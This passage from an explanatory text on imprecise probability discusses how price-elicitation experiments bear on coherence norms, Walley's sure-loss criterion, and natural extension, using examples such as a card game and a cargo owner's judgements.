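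The method relies on people reporting honestly that they are unsure. Whatever price the experimenter draws, a participant either trades or doesn't, so she earns nothing extra by saying she is unsure. The same difficulty arises with scores for interval forecasts.

### Can an experiment count against a norm?

Since coherence is a norm, people whose prices violate it may be making mistakes. A seller who learns that she has given up a certain $10 for $9.30 would probably want to change her prices, in which case her original prices don't count against the theory. It would be a stronger objection if people understood the conflict and still kept their prices. An experiment could show participants the combined result of their trades and let them revise their prices, once for a sure loss and once for a milder conflict like the price of 88 for Z. If they changed their prices only to avoid the sure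 loss, that would support Walley's suggestion that avoiding sure loss describes people better than full coherence does.

A wider gap under ignorance would not show that the theory is right either, because dislike of missing information also widens the gap. Even if the theory correctly predicted a common response, that would not show that the response is reasonable.

The experiments count against using stated prices as direct measurements of belief. An analyst who read the card-game prices as probabilities would conclude that people gave a winning card a probability between 0.43 and 0.47, even though they knew that exactly 50 of the 100 cards would win. Comparisons like the cargo owner's three judgements avoid this particular distortion, because she doesn't have to imagine buying or selling anything. Natural extension then gives the prices she ought to act on, whether or not she would have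 named them herself.
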